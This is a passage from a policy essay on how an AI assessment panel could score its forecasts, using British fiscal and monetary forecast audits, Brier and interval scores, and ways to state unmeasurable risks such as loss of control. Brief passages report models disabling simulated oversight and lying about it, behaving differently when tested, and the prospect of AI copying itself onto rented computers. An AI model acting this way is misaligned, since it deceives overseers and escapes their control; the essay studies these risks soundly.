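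The yearly papers leave out most of what makes an IPCC report slow, such as regional impacts and long-range projections. An AI panel could divide its work the same way. It could update measured quantities, such as task length or data-centre spending, several times a year with a fixed method and a light review, and leave judgements about what they imply to the full report. The UN panel's first brief instead drew conclusions about loss of control from a new kind of incident, although the panel's briefs get a lighter review than its full reports.

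### Two audits of economic forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the British government's official five-year forecasts of the economy and the public finances. In its yearly audit, it compares old forecasts with what happened and splits each gap into four parts. The first three are the effects of policies the government announced later, an economy that grew or shrank more than expected, and changes in what statisticians count as public money. The fourth is the remainder, called the forecasting difference, which includes faults in the OBR's models and judgements.

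The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) applies this to the financial year 2024–25. These three examples are in billions of pounds, and none involved a change in what statisticians count.

| Tax and date of forecast | Forecast | Actual | Gap | Due to the economy | Due to later policy | Forecasting difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax and National Insurance, March 2023 | 458.6 | 477.3 | +18.8 | +43.6 | −19.2 | −5.6 |
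| Value added tax, March 2024 | 175.6 | 173.3 | −2.3 | −3.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Onshore corporation tax, March 2024 | 98.4 | 90.0 | −8.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −9.1 |

The largest gap is in income tax, mostly because wages rose faster than anyone expected, and the government then cut National Insurance. The OBR's own methods did worst on corporation tax. Neither the economy nor policy explains why that forecast was too high, so the OBR is reviewing its equations for company income and deductions.

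The split also exposes errors that cancel. Total tax receipts in 2024–25 were close to the March 2024 forecast only because the economy pushed receipts up by £20 billion and the forecasting difference pulled them down by the same amount.

The OBR scored its scenarios too. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, it published an upside, a central and a downside case. Economic output stayed within their range, but inflation did not, because all three cases assumed the same path for prices. The central case projected that prices would rise 7.7% over five years, but they rose 23.8%. If an AI panel's scenarios differ only in the pace of progress, the outcome could likewise fall outside their range because of an assumption they all share.

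The Bank of England started later, after inflation had far exceeded its forecasts and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, had reviewed its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended that staff identify significant errors and their causes, especially errors not caused by surprises in the inputs. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) was the first result of this recommendation.

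The Bank makes its forecasts conditional on market expectations of interest rates and energy prices. To measure how much error came from those inputs, its staff reran the forecast with the actual values. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. Energy prices explained about half of that error, and other global factors explained most of the rest. But these shocks could not fully explain why the Bank's forecasts of inflation and wages stayed too low after 2022. The staff suspect that wage rises fed back into prices more than their models allowed.

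They also compared the Bank's forecasts with those that simpler models would have made from the data available at the time. The Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points before the pandemic to 3.7 after it, but the simpler models also got worse, and none did better overall. For unemployment up to a year ahead, a model that used only past unemployment rates forecast more accurately than the Bank.

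An AI panel could use both techniques if it published its assumptions about computing power, just as climate modellers need published emissions assumptions to correct for emissions. The simplest forecast to compare its projections with would assume that last year's trend continues. If the panel's projections of measurable quantities are no more accurate than that forecast, it should explain what its experts' judgement adds.

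### Asking the same questions every time

An audit needs statements that can be compared from one edition to the next. AI100, a study that Stanford University plans to run for a century, gets them by returning to the same questions every five years. Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026) describes the third edition, published in November. Its panel answered 12 questions, compared events since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments, and concluded that few people had predicted where AI would be today. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, was to discuss in a talk about the report why insiders in the field had underestimated how far developers could get by scaling up the transformer, the design behind today's language models (Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026)).

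Standing questions keep a report from quietly dropping a subject. If the AI Safety Report had one about environmental harm, its 2026 writers would have had to answer it or explain why they had dropped it. But a standing question can still produce answers that nobody can score, such as "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?" in the 2021 edition of AI100. A panel would also need standing questions that require a number, such as the length of software task that the best system will complete in half its attempts two years from now.

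### Scoring a probability

The Brier score grades forecasts of events that either happen or do not. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a panel and a bolder rival each forecast five events for the end of 2027. All the probabilities and outcomes here are invented.

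| Event by 31 December 2027 | Outcome | Panel | Panel's squared gap | Rival | Rival's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes half of software tasks that take a person a month | Happens | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| One AI company's yearly revenue passes $200 billion | Happens | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| AI uses over 7% of US electricity | Does not happen | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
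| US unemployment passes 7% | Does not happen | 10% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
| The US requires safety tests before an AI model's release | Happens | 30% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.158 | | 0.170 |

The panel wins narrowly. If the United States had not passed the testing law, the panel would have scored 0.078 and the rival 0.010, so which of them looks like the better forecaster depends on a single vote in Congress.

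Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and writes 70% can expect a score of 0.21. Writing 90% or 50% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25. This doesn't work for words that cover a range of probabilities, because they don't give a single number to score. If a panel writes "likely" in the IPCC's sense of 66–100% and the event does not happen, its squared gap could be anything from 0.44 to 1.

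Five outcomes also provide very little evidence about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. If a panel gives five independent events an 80% chance each and is well calibrated, at least four will happen about 74% of the time. If the panel is overconfident and the true chance is 60%, at least four will still happen about 34% of the time, so four hits out of five are weak evidence either way. With 100 such forecasts, a reader could tell the two panels apart, because the calibrated one would usually see between 72 and 88 events happen and the overconfident one between 50 and 70.

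AI forecasts tend to succeed or fail together, so a panel would need several years of forecasts on varied subjects, from benchmarks to employment, before its record meant much. In the meantime, it could learn from individual misses, as the OBR does.

### Scoring a range

Many useful forecasts give a quantity with a range around it. As in the test of the ice-sheet experts, a fair score has to reward narrow ranges as well as hits. The interval score does this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing, so a lower score is better. For an 80% range, which should contain the outcome eight times in ten, the penalty for a miss is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range.

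Suppose one group expects AI to use 5–10% of US electricity in 2030 and another expects 3–15%. If the actual share is 8%, the first group scores 5 and the second scores 12, and the lower score is better. If the share is 11%, the first group's score rises to 15 because it gets a penalty of 10 for missing, so the second group's 12 is better.

A panel should score forecasts of exponentially growing quantities in doublings. Suppose it forecasts that AI will complete tasks of 20 to 80 hours. An outcome of 160 hours is double the top of the range, and an outcome of 10 hours is half the bottom, so the two misses are equally bad as judgements of growth. Scoring in hours gives the first miss 860 and the second 160, while scoring in doublings gives both 12.

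### A revision record

Scores show how far off a panel was. To show why its view changed, the panel can keep a public revision record with an entry for every important statement it alters or drops. The IPCC's error procedure deals only with mistakes that authors could have avoided, whereas most entries in this record would concern statements that were reasonable when the panel made them.

Each entry would show the old statement, with its date, beside the new one. It would also list one or more of four causes for the change.

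- Evidence: researchers have measured the same thing again or better.
- Method: the panel calculates the figure differently, as the IPCC did with the top of its sea-level range in 2007.
- Definition: the words have a new meaning, as "loss of control" did between the Safety Report and the UN panel's brief.
- The world: the thing itself has changed.

Finally, it would name any members who disagreed, with their reasons.

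Neither AI body keeps such a record. Here is a draft entry for a figure in the 2026 Safety Report that has doubled four times.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old statement, February 2026 | The best AI systems complete half of software tasks that take a person about 2.5 hours |
| New statement, November 2026 | They complete half of tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours) |
| Evidence | One doubling. METR had already measured about five hours by January, before the report came out |
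| The world | About 1.4 doublings are what the report's own trend of one every seven months implied for the next ten months. Faster progress explains some or all of the remaining 1.6 |
| Method | METR added longer tasks to its tests in November. Their share of the remaining 1.6 doublings is unknown |
| Definition | No change: 50% success in both statements |
| Disagreement | None on record among the report's writers. An outside reanalysis of METR's data found that its figures could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

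An official can see two separate problems. The figure was already out of date when it was published, which a later cut-off date would fix, and the assumed pace was probably too slow, which affects every projection to 2030. METR can also use the unknown share in the method row to decide what to measure. It could run a few older models on the new tasks and see how much their results change.

### Do published misses discredit the forecaster?

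Opponents of a panel will quote its misses. Yahoo Finance covered the Bank's audit under the headline *Bank of England admits inflation bungle*. The day after the OBR published its own audit, GB News reported an "OBR blunder" of about £60 billion (Sledge 2026, *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*). Part of that gap was spending that the government added after the forecast.

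The Treasury has also used the OBR's audits to defend the OBR. When asked in Parliament how accurate the OBR was, the Treasury cited the OBR's own review, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The review had found the OBR about as accurate as outside forecasters, and usually more accurate than the Treasury had been on growth and borrowing.

In September 2026 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, finished an inquiry into the OBR's first 15 years. Its report, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), rejected calls for fundamental reform and asked the OBR for an additional forecast ten years ahead, twice as far as its existing one. The request suggests that the OBR's published errors had not made the MPs lose faith in it.

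This is one case, and the OBR has protection that an AI panel lacks. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) notes that the government needs the committee's consent to dismiss any of the OBR's three leading members. Nobody holds an equivalent veto for the UN panel, and the United States voted against its appointment. Keeping quiet about its errors would not protect the panel, because outsiders can count them. *Improving forecasting accuracy at the OBR*, evidence from Oxford economists to the same inquiry, says that the OBR had made large systematic errors since 2010. A panel that publishes its own audit can at least explain what caused its errors.

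### Do authors retreat into vagueness?

The Bank of England gives this worry some support. Its forecasts used to represent the "best collective judgement" of the committee that sets interest rates. They are now projections that a majority of members consider "reasonable baselines", which commits each member to much less. Bernanke had also advised the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to retire the fan chart, which showed the probabilities around it (Aikman and Barwell, 2026, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*). But the new wording came before the first audit, so the published misses cannot have caused it. The Bank also still publishes figures three years ahead that anyone can score.

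Conditional wording can also let forecasters escape accountability, as it did with the IEA's solar scenarios. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor, a member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, similarly defends the Bank's "what-if" forecasts. But the Bank has rerun its forecasts with actual energy prices, which shows that an auditor can test the "what-if" part too.

John Redwood, a former Conservative minister, advises against ever giving a single figure for a deficit or an inflation rate five years out, partly because an election will probably change policy before then (*The OBR does not help control debt and deficits*, 2026). The advice is sound, but it still allows a range, which can be graded with the interval score.

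The law requires the OBR to publish forecasts twice a year and assess them, so it could not stop even if it wanted to. An AI panel could bind itself through its rules of procedure, by fixing a list of numerical questions before its members know the answers. Outsiders should choose some of the questions, since authors who pick their own can improve their score by including near-certainties. Scoring might make AI reports vaguer, but they can be vague without it, as the UN panel's undated list of possible futures was.

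## How should a report state a severe risk that cannot be measured?

A panel can score its forecasts of test results and company revenue, but it cannot build a track record on catastrophes that have never happened. The two that dominate the debate about AI are loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon. Researchers dispute whether a panel should give a probability for either. A panel that gives no probability can still report how the risk is changing, what would make it worse and how well anyone has tested for it.

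The AI Safety Report has described the odds of losing control only in words, and its wording has changed. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious" and adds that expert opinion can guide readers but cannot replace research. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides experts into three groups. The 2026 chapter by Bengio and colleagues has only two, because it no longer separates those who think the risk likely from those who see a modest likelihood. Readers cannot tell whether the experts changed their views or the writers shortened the sentence.

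### The case against a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a reason that does not depend on a contested belief. A probability meets this standard only if the forecaster can explain where it came from. Forecasters could base it on past cases, a tested theory or their own judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI.

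Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons shows whether companies will build AI that surpasses people, or whether people would lose control of it.

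Theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. Scientists can then use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no such model for AI, because the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond to it.

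Estimates of such a risk therefore depend on judgement, and judgements differ greatly. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated both when AI would win Olympiad gold and how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper figure is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower figure. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

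A good track record cannot show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never answers below 1%. Giving 1% to a one-in-a-million event usually brings a Brier penalty of only 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the forecaster who never goes below 1% is worse. They also suspect that AI researchers' estimates of the risk are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to enter the field.

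They worry most about how officials would use a probability estimate. Even a 1% chance, multiplied by billions of deaths, could justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They accept forecasts of nearer events, such as test results and economic effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the essay that anyone who did use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. This weakens the reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures, though it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

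The argument also applies less to smaller catastrophes. People have attacked others with chemical and biological weapons before, so an analyst can count past attempts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian law that defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Events of that size are rare, but they have happened before.

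### Why some forecasters give one anyway

Defenders of forecasting answer that governments cannot avoid relying on odds, even if they leave them unstated. Suppose a programme costs €1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does €10 trillion of harm. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.02%. A government that believes these figures and still declines is acting as if the chance were below 0.02%. Experts who put the chance at 0.38% and experts who put it at 3% would both fund the programme, so a panel could agree that the chance is above 0.02% without agreeing on what it is.

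A break-even calculation works only if the estimate of harm is reasonable. If analysts count every person who might ever live, the break-even chance falls so low that no evidence could show the risk is below it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God.

Their own advice also depends on odds, since they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should do some good whether the risk is high or negligible.

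The spread of estimates is also worth publishing. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.01% and five put it at 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 0.3%, so the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of about 16. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest on AI forecasts, Bates argues that averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. A panel could also report what evidence would change each member's estimate. If both groups name the same experiment, governments know which experiment to fund.

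Michael Smithson and colleagues found that people trust sources that agree on something vague more than sources that give precise but conflicting answers. Some readers may therefore trust a panel less if it publishes a hundredfold spread in estimates than if it writes "experts disagree".

Forecasters can predict steps on the way to a catastrophe, and a panel can score those predictions. Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that lets them do so. One relevant capability is copying themselves to new computers. When the 2026 edition came out, AI systems could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Forecasters could predict whether an AI system will pass these checks in a test run by outsiders by 31 December 2027, and the panel could then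 clearly determine whether they were right.

A rise in repeated forecasts can also be a warning, even when the probabilities themselves are doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

Unlike war, though, a loss of control has no precedent. Someone who predicts the identity checks correctly may still be wrong about whether a system that can copy itself would escape for good. A detailed chain of steps can also mislead readers, because people tend to judge an event more probable once someone breaks it into parts, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed.

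### A ladder of precision

In 2005 the climate researchers Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai proposed a way to choose how precise a statement should be. Authors start with the most precise form and move down one step at a time until they reach one they can justify, recording their reasons at each step. This table shows one possible way to place AI examples on that scale.

| Form of statement | What authors must be able to defend | Example |
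|---|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | Its shape and its extremes | A released model's score if someone repeats a test tomorrow |
| Bounds | The 5th and 95th percentiles | Length of software tasks that AI will complete a year from now |
| Order of magnitude | A rough size that holds under different assumptions | Growth in training compute by 2030 |
| Expected direction | Why a rise is much more plausible than a fall, or the reverse | How much AI helps novices who want a biological weapon |
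| Ambiguous direction | Good arguments for both | Whether AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders |
| Effective ignorance | Why even the arguments about direction are weak | Whether far more capable systems would try to evade control |

Effective ignorance means that scientists know too little about what drives the quantity in question, even if they know other things about the subject. A panel that put loss of control in this category could still report a great deal about current systems, including that models in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about doing so.

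The ladder would stop a panel from treating all severe risks alike. The 2026 edition gives evidence of a direction for biological misuse, since AI systems now match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether and how today's behaviour would scale up. Describing both risks as having an "uncertain likelihood" would be accurate but would hide this difference.

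Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, gives a reason to be cautious about the lower steps. People often invoke "deep uncertainty" to prevent anyone from quantifying a risk, and this causes trouble when one uncertain finding feeds into another. If a panel puts the chance that AI gives an attacker real help at 30–50%, but says only that the number of attackers is "rising", nobody can combine the two. Report authors may also prefer the lower steps because nobody can prove "we do not know" wrong. The written reasons are the main protection against this, but only if reviewers read them.

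A panel can often say more by making the statement conditional. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why the unconditional probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to interpret. An asteroid's path does not depend on people, so astronomers can estimate what the risk would be if nobody acted. AI is dangerous only because of what people do, and companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of selling them, so there is no clear case in which nobody acts.

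A report can state a severe risk conditionally, by naming the actions that would raise it. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system with access to cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. A panel could therefore state, without giving a probability, that granting an agent this access raises the risk of losing control of it. Governments and companies decide which agents get access, so such a statement is more useful to them than a single probability for the century.

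### "Cannot be ruled out"

In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI called its measures precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence that its model could provide such help. Anthropic had not found definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold either, but could not rule out that further testing would find some.

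The phrase "cannot be ruled out" makes sense as a rule for action because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. But it describes a risk poorly because it applies to almost anything, including aliens landing next year. Whether a company can rule something out also depends on how good its test was.

Suppose a company has 20 novices attempt a laboratory task without AI and 20 attempt it with AI, and two in each group succeed. The success rate is 10% in both groups, but with so few people the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the company cannot rule out that AI triples a novice's chances. If it tested the same AI system with 2,000 people in each group and 200 in each succeeded, the range would be about 9–11%, and the company could rule out a tripling.

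A panel that says a risk "cannot be ruled out" should add what testers looked for, the smallest effect they could have detected, and what result would have confirmed the risk or ruled it out. The IPCC's statement that a sea-level rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out was useful because it gave planners a figure to plan for.

### What risk modellers can quantify

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop with 22 experts about calculating the risks of AI, mainly from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Modellers usually divide an attack into steps. They estimate how many people attempt it, how often, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows, and then how much AI changes each estimate. The paper compares two such methods, and some of its authors helped develop both, so its optimism about modelling should be discounted somewhat.

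Cyberattacks are the easiest to model because security researchers share a detailed catalogue of attackers' methods. No equivalent exists for biological attacks or loss of control. Even for cyberattacks, records of past incidents rarely show whether attackers used AI, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources.

Most current models also assume that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the same AI skill decides all five, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Modelling the dependencies between steps properly is laborious, since five steps have ten pairs and ten steps have 45.

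No model can cover every way an attack might happen, so the workshop's participants thought many of these estimates are effectively lower bounds. A lower bound can show which defence is worth buying first, but not that a system is safe, because the missing scenarios might be the dangerous ones. Two models can also give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the defences in the same order. Jackson and colleagues think agreement on the ranking may matter more to a decision than accurate totals.

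They recommend using several models with different assumptions instead of one official model. Comparing results that differ shows which assumptions matter most. Agreement between models should raise confidence only if the modellers chose their inputs separately.

Validation is the weakest part, because nobody can compare a model of an unprecedented catastrophe with outcomes. Modellers can test parts of it, for example by checking an estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers against a randomised trial. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the answer. The participants wanted teams to record every assumption with its evidence and to update their risk models after important developments, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, instead of only on fixed dates.

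The participants liked the idea of a body similar to the IPCC that would draw together independently built models. They also thought the IPCC's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change. The comparisons of past projections with measurements only partly support the claim of understatement. An AI panel would face the pressure in a different form, because the companies whose systems it assesses also have reasons to present the risks as small. Jackson and colleagues do not settle how to insulate such a body from this pressure without excluding the governments and companies whose cooperation it needs.

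### Who produced the evidence

Much of the evidence on severe risks comes from the companies that sell the systems. Bengio and colleagues write that a recent study found AI helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no effect. The sentence does not mention that the new result comes from Anthropic's own documentation. Readers can learn this only from the reference, which is marked with an asterisk, like the references to many company documents.

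A panel could account for the origin of a result in its confidence rating, for example by capping the rating according to who ran the test.

| Mark | Origin of the result | Highest confidence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent teams repeated the test with similar results | Very high |
| B | Outside evaluators ran the test once | High |
| C | The developer ran it and published enough for others to repeat it | Medium |
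| D | The developer ran it and published only the result | Low |

A finding might then read "AI gives novices substantial help with these tasks (low confidence, D)". An official would see that the next step is to have someone else run the test.

A strict cap could undervalue a company's report of a danger in its own product. The company usually has little to gain from such a report, so it may deserve more trust than a reassuring one. A cap could also keep the most alarming evidence at low confidence for years, because outsiders often cannot repeat tests on biological weapons. The law restricts such experiments, and published details could help an attacker. Readers could then mistake low confidence for low risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies, which could let a few cleared teams repeat the tests. Even an A would not be conclusive,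 since a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them, whichever team runs them.

Other fields already grade evidence formally. Bommasani mentions GRADE, which public health researchers use to rate evidence before it informs policy. The AI Safety Report, by contrast, does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. It selects them for originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations, but does not show readers how any one source scored.

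### What the proposals for AI panels would change

Few proposals for an AI panel directly address severe, unmeasured risks. Bommasani recommends learning from the IPCC, whose authors can describe alternative interpretations and, when they cannot agree, use words tied to likelihood ranges. Those words convey disagreement poorly. If half of a panel thinks a catastrophe is nearly certain and the other half thinks it is nearly impossible, "about as likely as not" describes the average of their estimates, although no member holds that view.

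Tucker and colleagues' proposal to present competing views with the evidence for each would work better for loss of control. It would show why the camps differ, but without numbers readers still could not tell how far apart they are. Under Morse, Trager and Lall's plan, a two-thirds vote of a council of governments could have changed a panel's wording. Such a vote would be especially risky for a severe harm with thin evidence, because governments could soften the wording without contradicting any measurement.

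### One sentence rewritten

The executive summary of the 2026 AI Safety Report calls it "plausible" that progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. No outcome could contradict that sentence. A panel of 40 members writing in December 2026 could replace it with the three statements below. **All the probabilities, confidence levels and minority views in the table are invented.** The starting point, that the best systems complete half of software tasks that take a person about 40 hours, is real.

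| | Slower progress | Continued progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| If | the largest training run of 2028 uses less than 4 times the computing power of the largest in 2026 | the largest training run of 2027 uses at least 4 times the computing power of the largest in 2026 | by the end of 2028, AI outperforms human researchers on month-long AI research projects in an outside test |
| then | on 31 December 2028, the best system will complete half of tasks of no more than 320 hours | by 31 December 2027, the best system will complete half of tasks of 160 hours | during 2030, the computing power needed to match an older model will fall at least 27-fold |
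| Likelihood | More likely than not (55–75%) | Likely (70–85%) | A small probability (10–30%) |
| Confidence | Low | Medium | Low |
| Minority view | 6 members say 20–40%, because better training methods could replace the missing computing power | 5 members say 30–50%, because longer tasks need judgement that current training does not teach | 3 members give no probability, because they know of no comparable case |

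The first two conditions use computing power because it has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training run of 2028 would use about 25 times as much as the largest of 2026. Training efficiency usually improves about threefold a year, so a 27-fold fall in one year would be three years of gains, the same pace as six years of progress in two. This measure compares against an older model, so it still works if AI becomes too capable for the longest test tasks to measure.

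The rewrite has serious faults, including gaps between its conditions, whereas the original sentence covered every case. If computing power triples in 2027 and again in 2028, neither of the first two statements applies, and the panel has told governments nothing about what to expect.

Outsiders may also be unable to check the conditions, because companies need not publish how much computing power they use. The size of the largest training run may be a weak guide to what the best system can do. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power.

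The outcomes are also measured with uncertainty. If METR's figures can be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true value behind a reading of 160 hours could be anywhere from about 70 to 370 hours. The panel might therefore score a success or a failure because of an error in the test.

The third statement is stronger than its evidence supports. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai argue that giving a likelihood with low confidence is confusing, because readers cannot know how to use a number that its authors doubt. On their ladder, the panel should move down to a less precise statement and write only that faster progress becomes more probable if AI outperforms human researchers. Officials would no longer have the 10–30% range, but they also could not mistake it for a measurement.

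The table also omits the chance that each condition will hold. If the third condition has a 40% chance of holding, it adds only 4–12 percentage points to the overall chance of such a speed-up. A row for these chances would help a finance ministry, but the table already has too many numbers for a summary that ministers read in a few minutes. Many ministers would remember "160 hours by 2027" and forget the condition.

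Most importantly, all three statements concern what AI can do, and none mentions harm. A system that can complete a month of programming is not necessarily out of control. To cover the severe risk, the panel would need a fourth statement, such as: "If companies let systems this capable rent computers and copy their own code without human approval, the risk of people being unable to stop one will rise (expected direction; no probability given)." Nobody could score that statement, but a regulator could act on it by requiring that approval.
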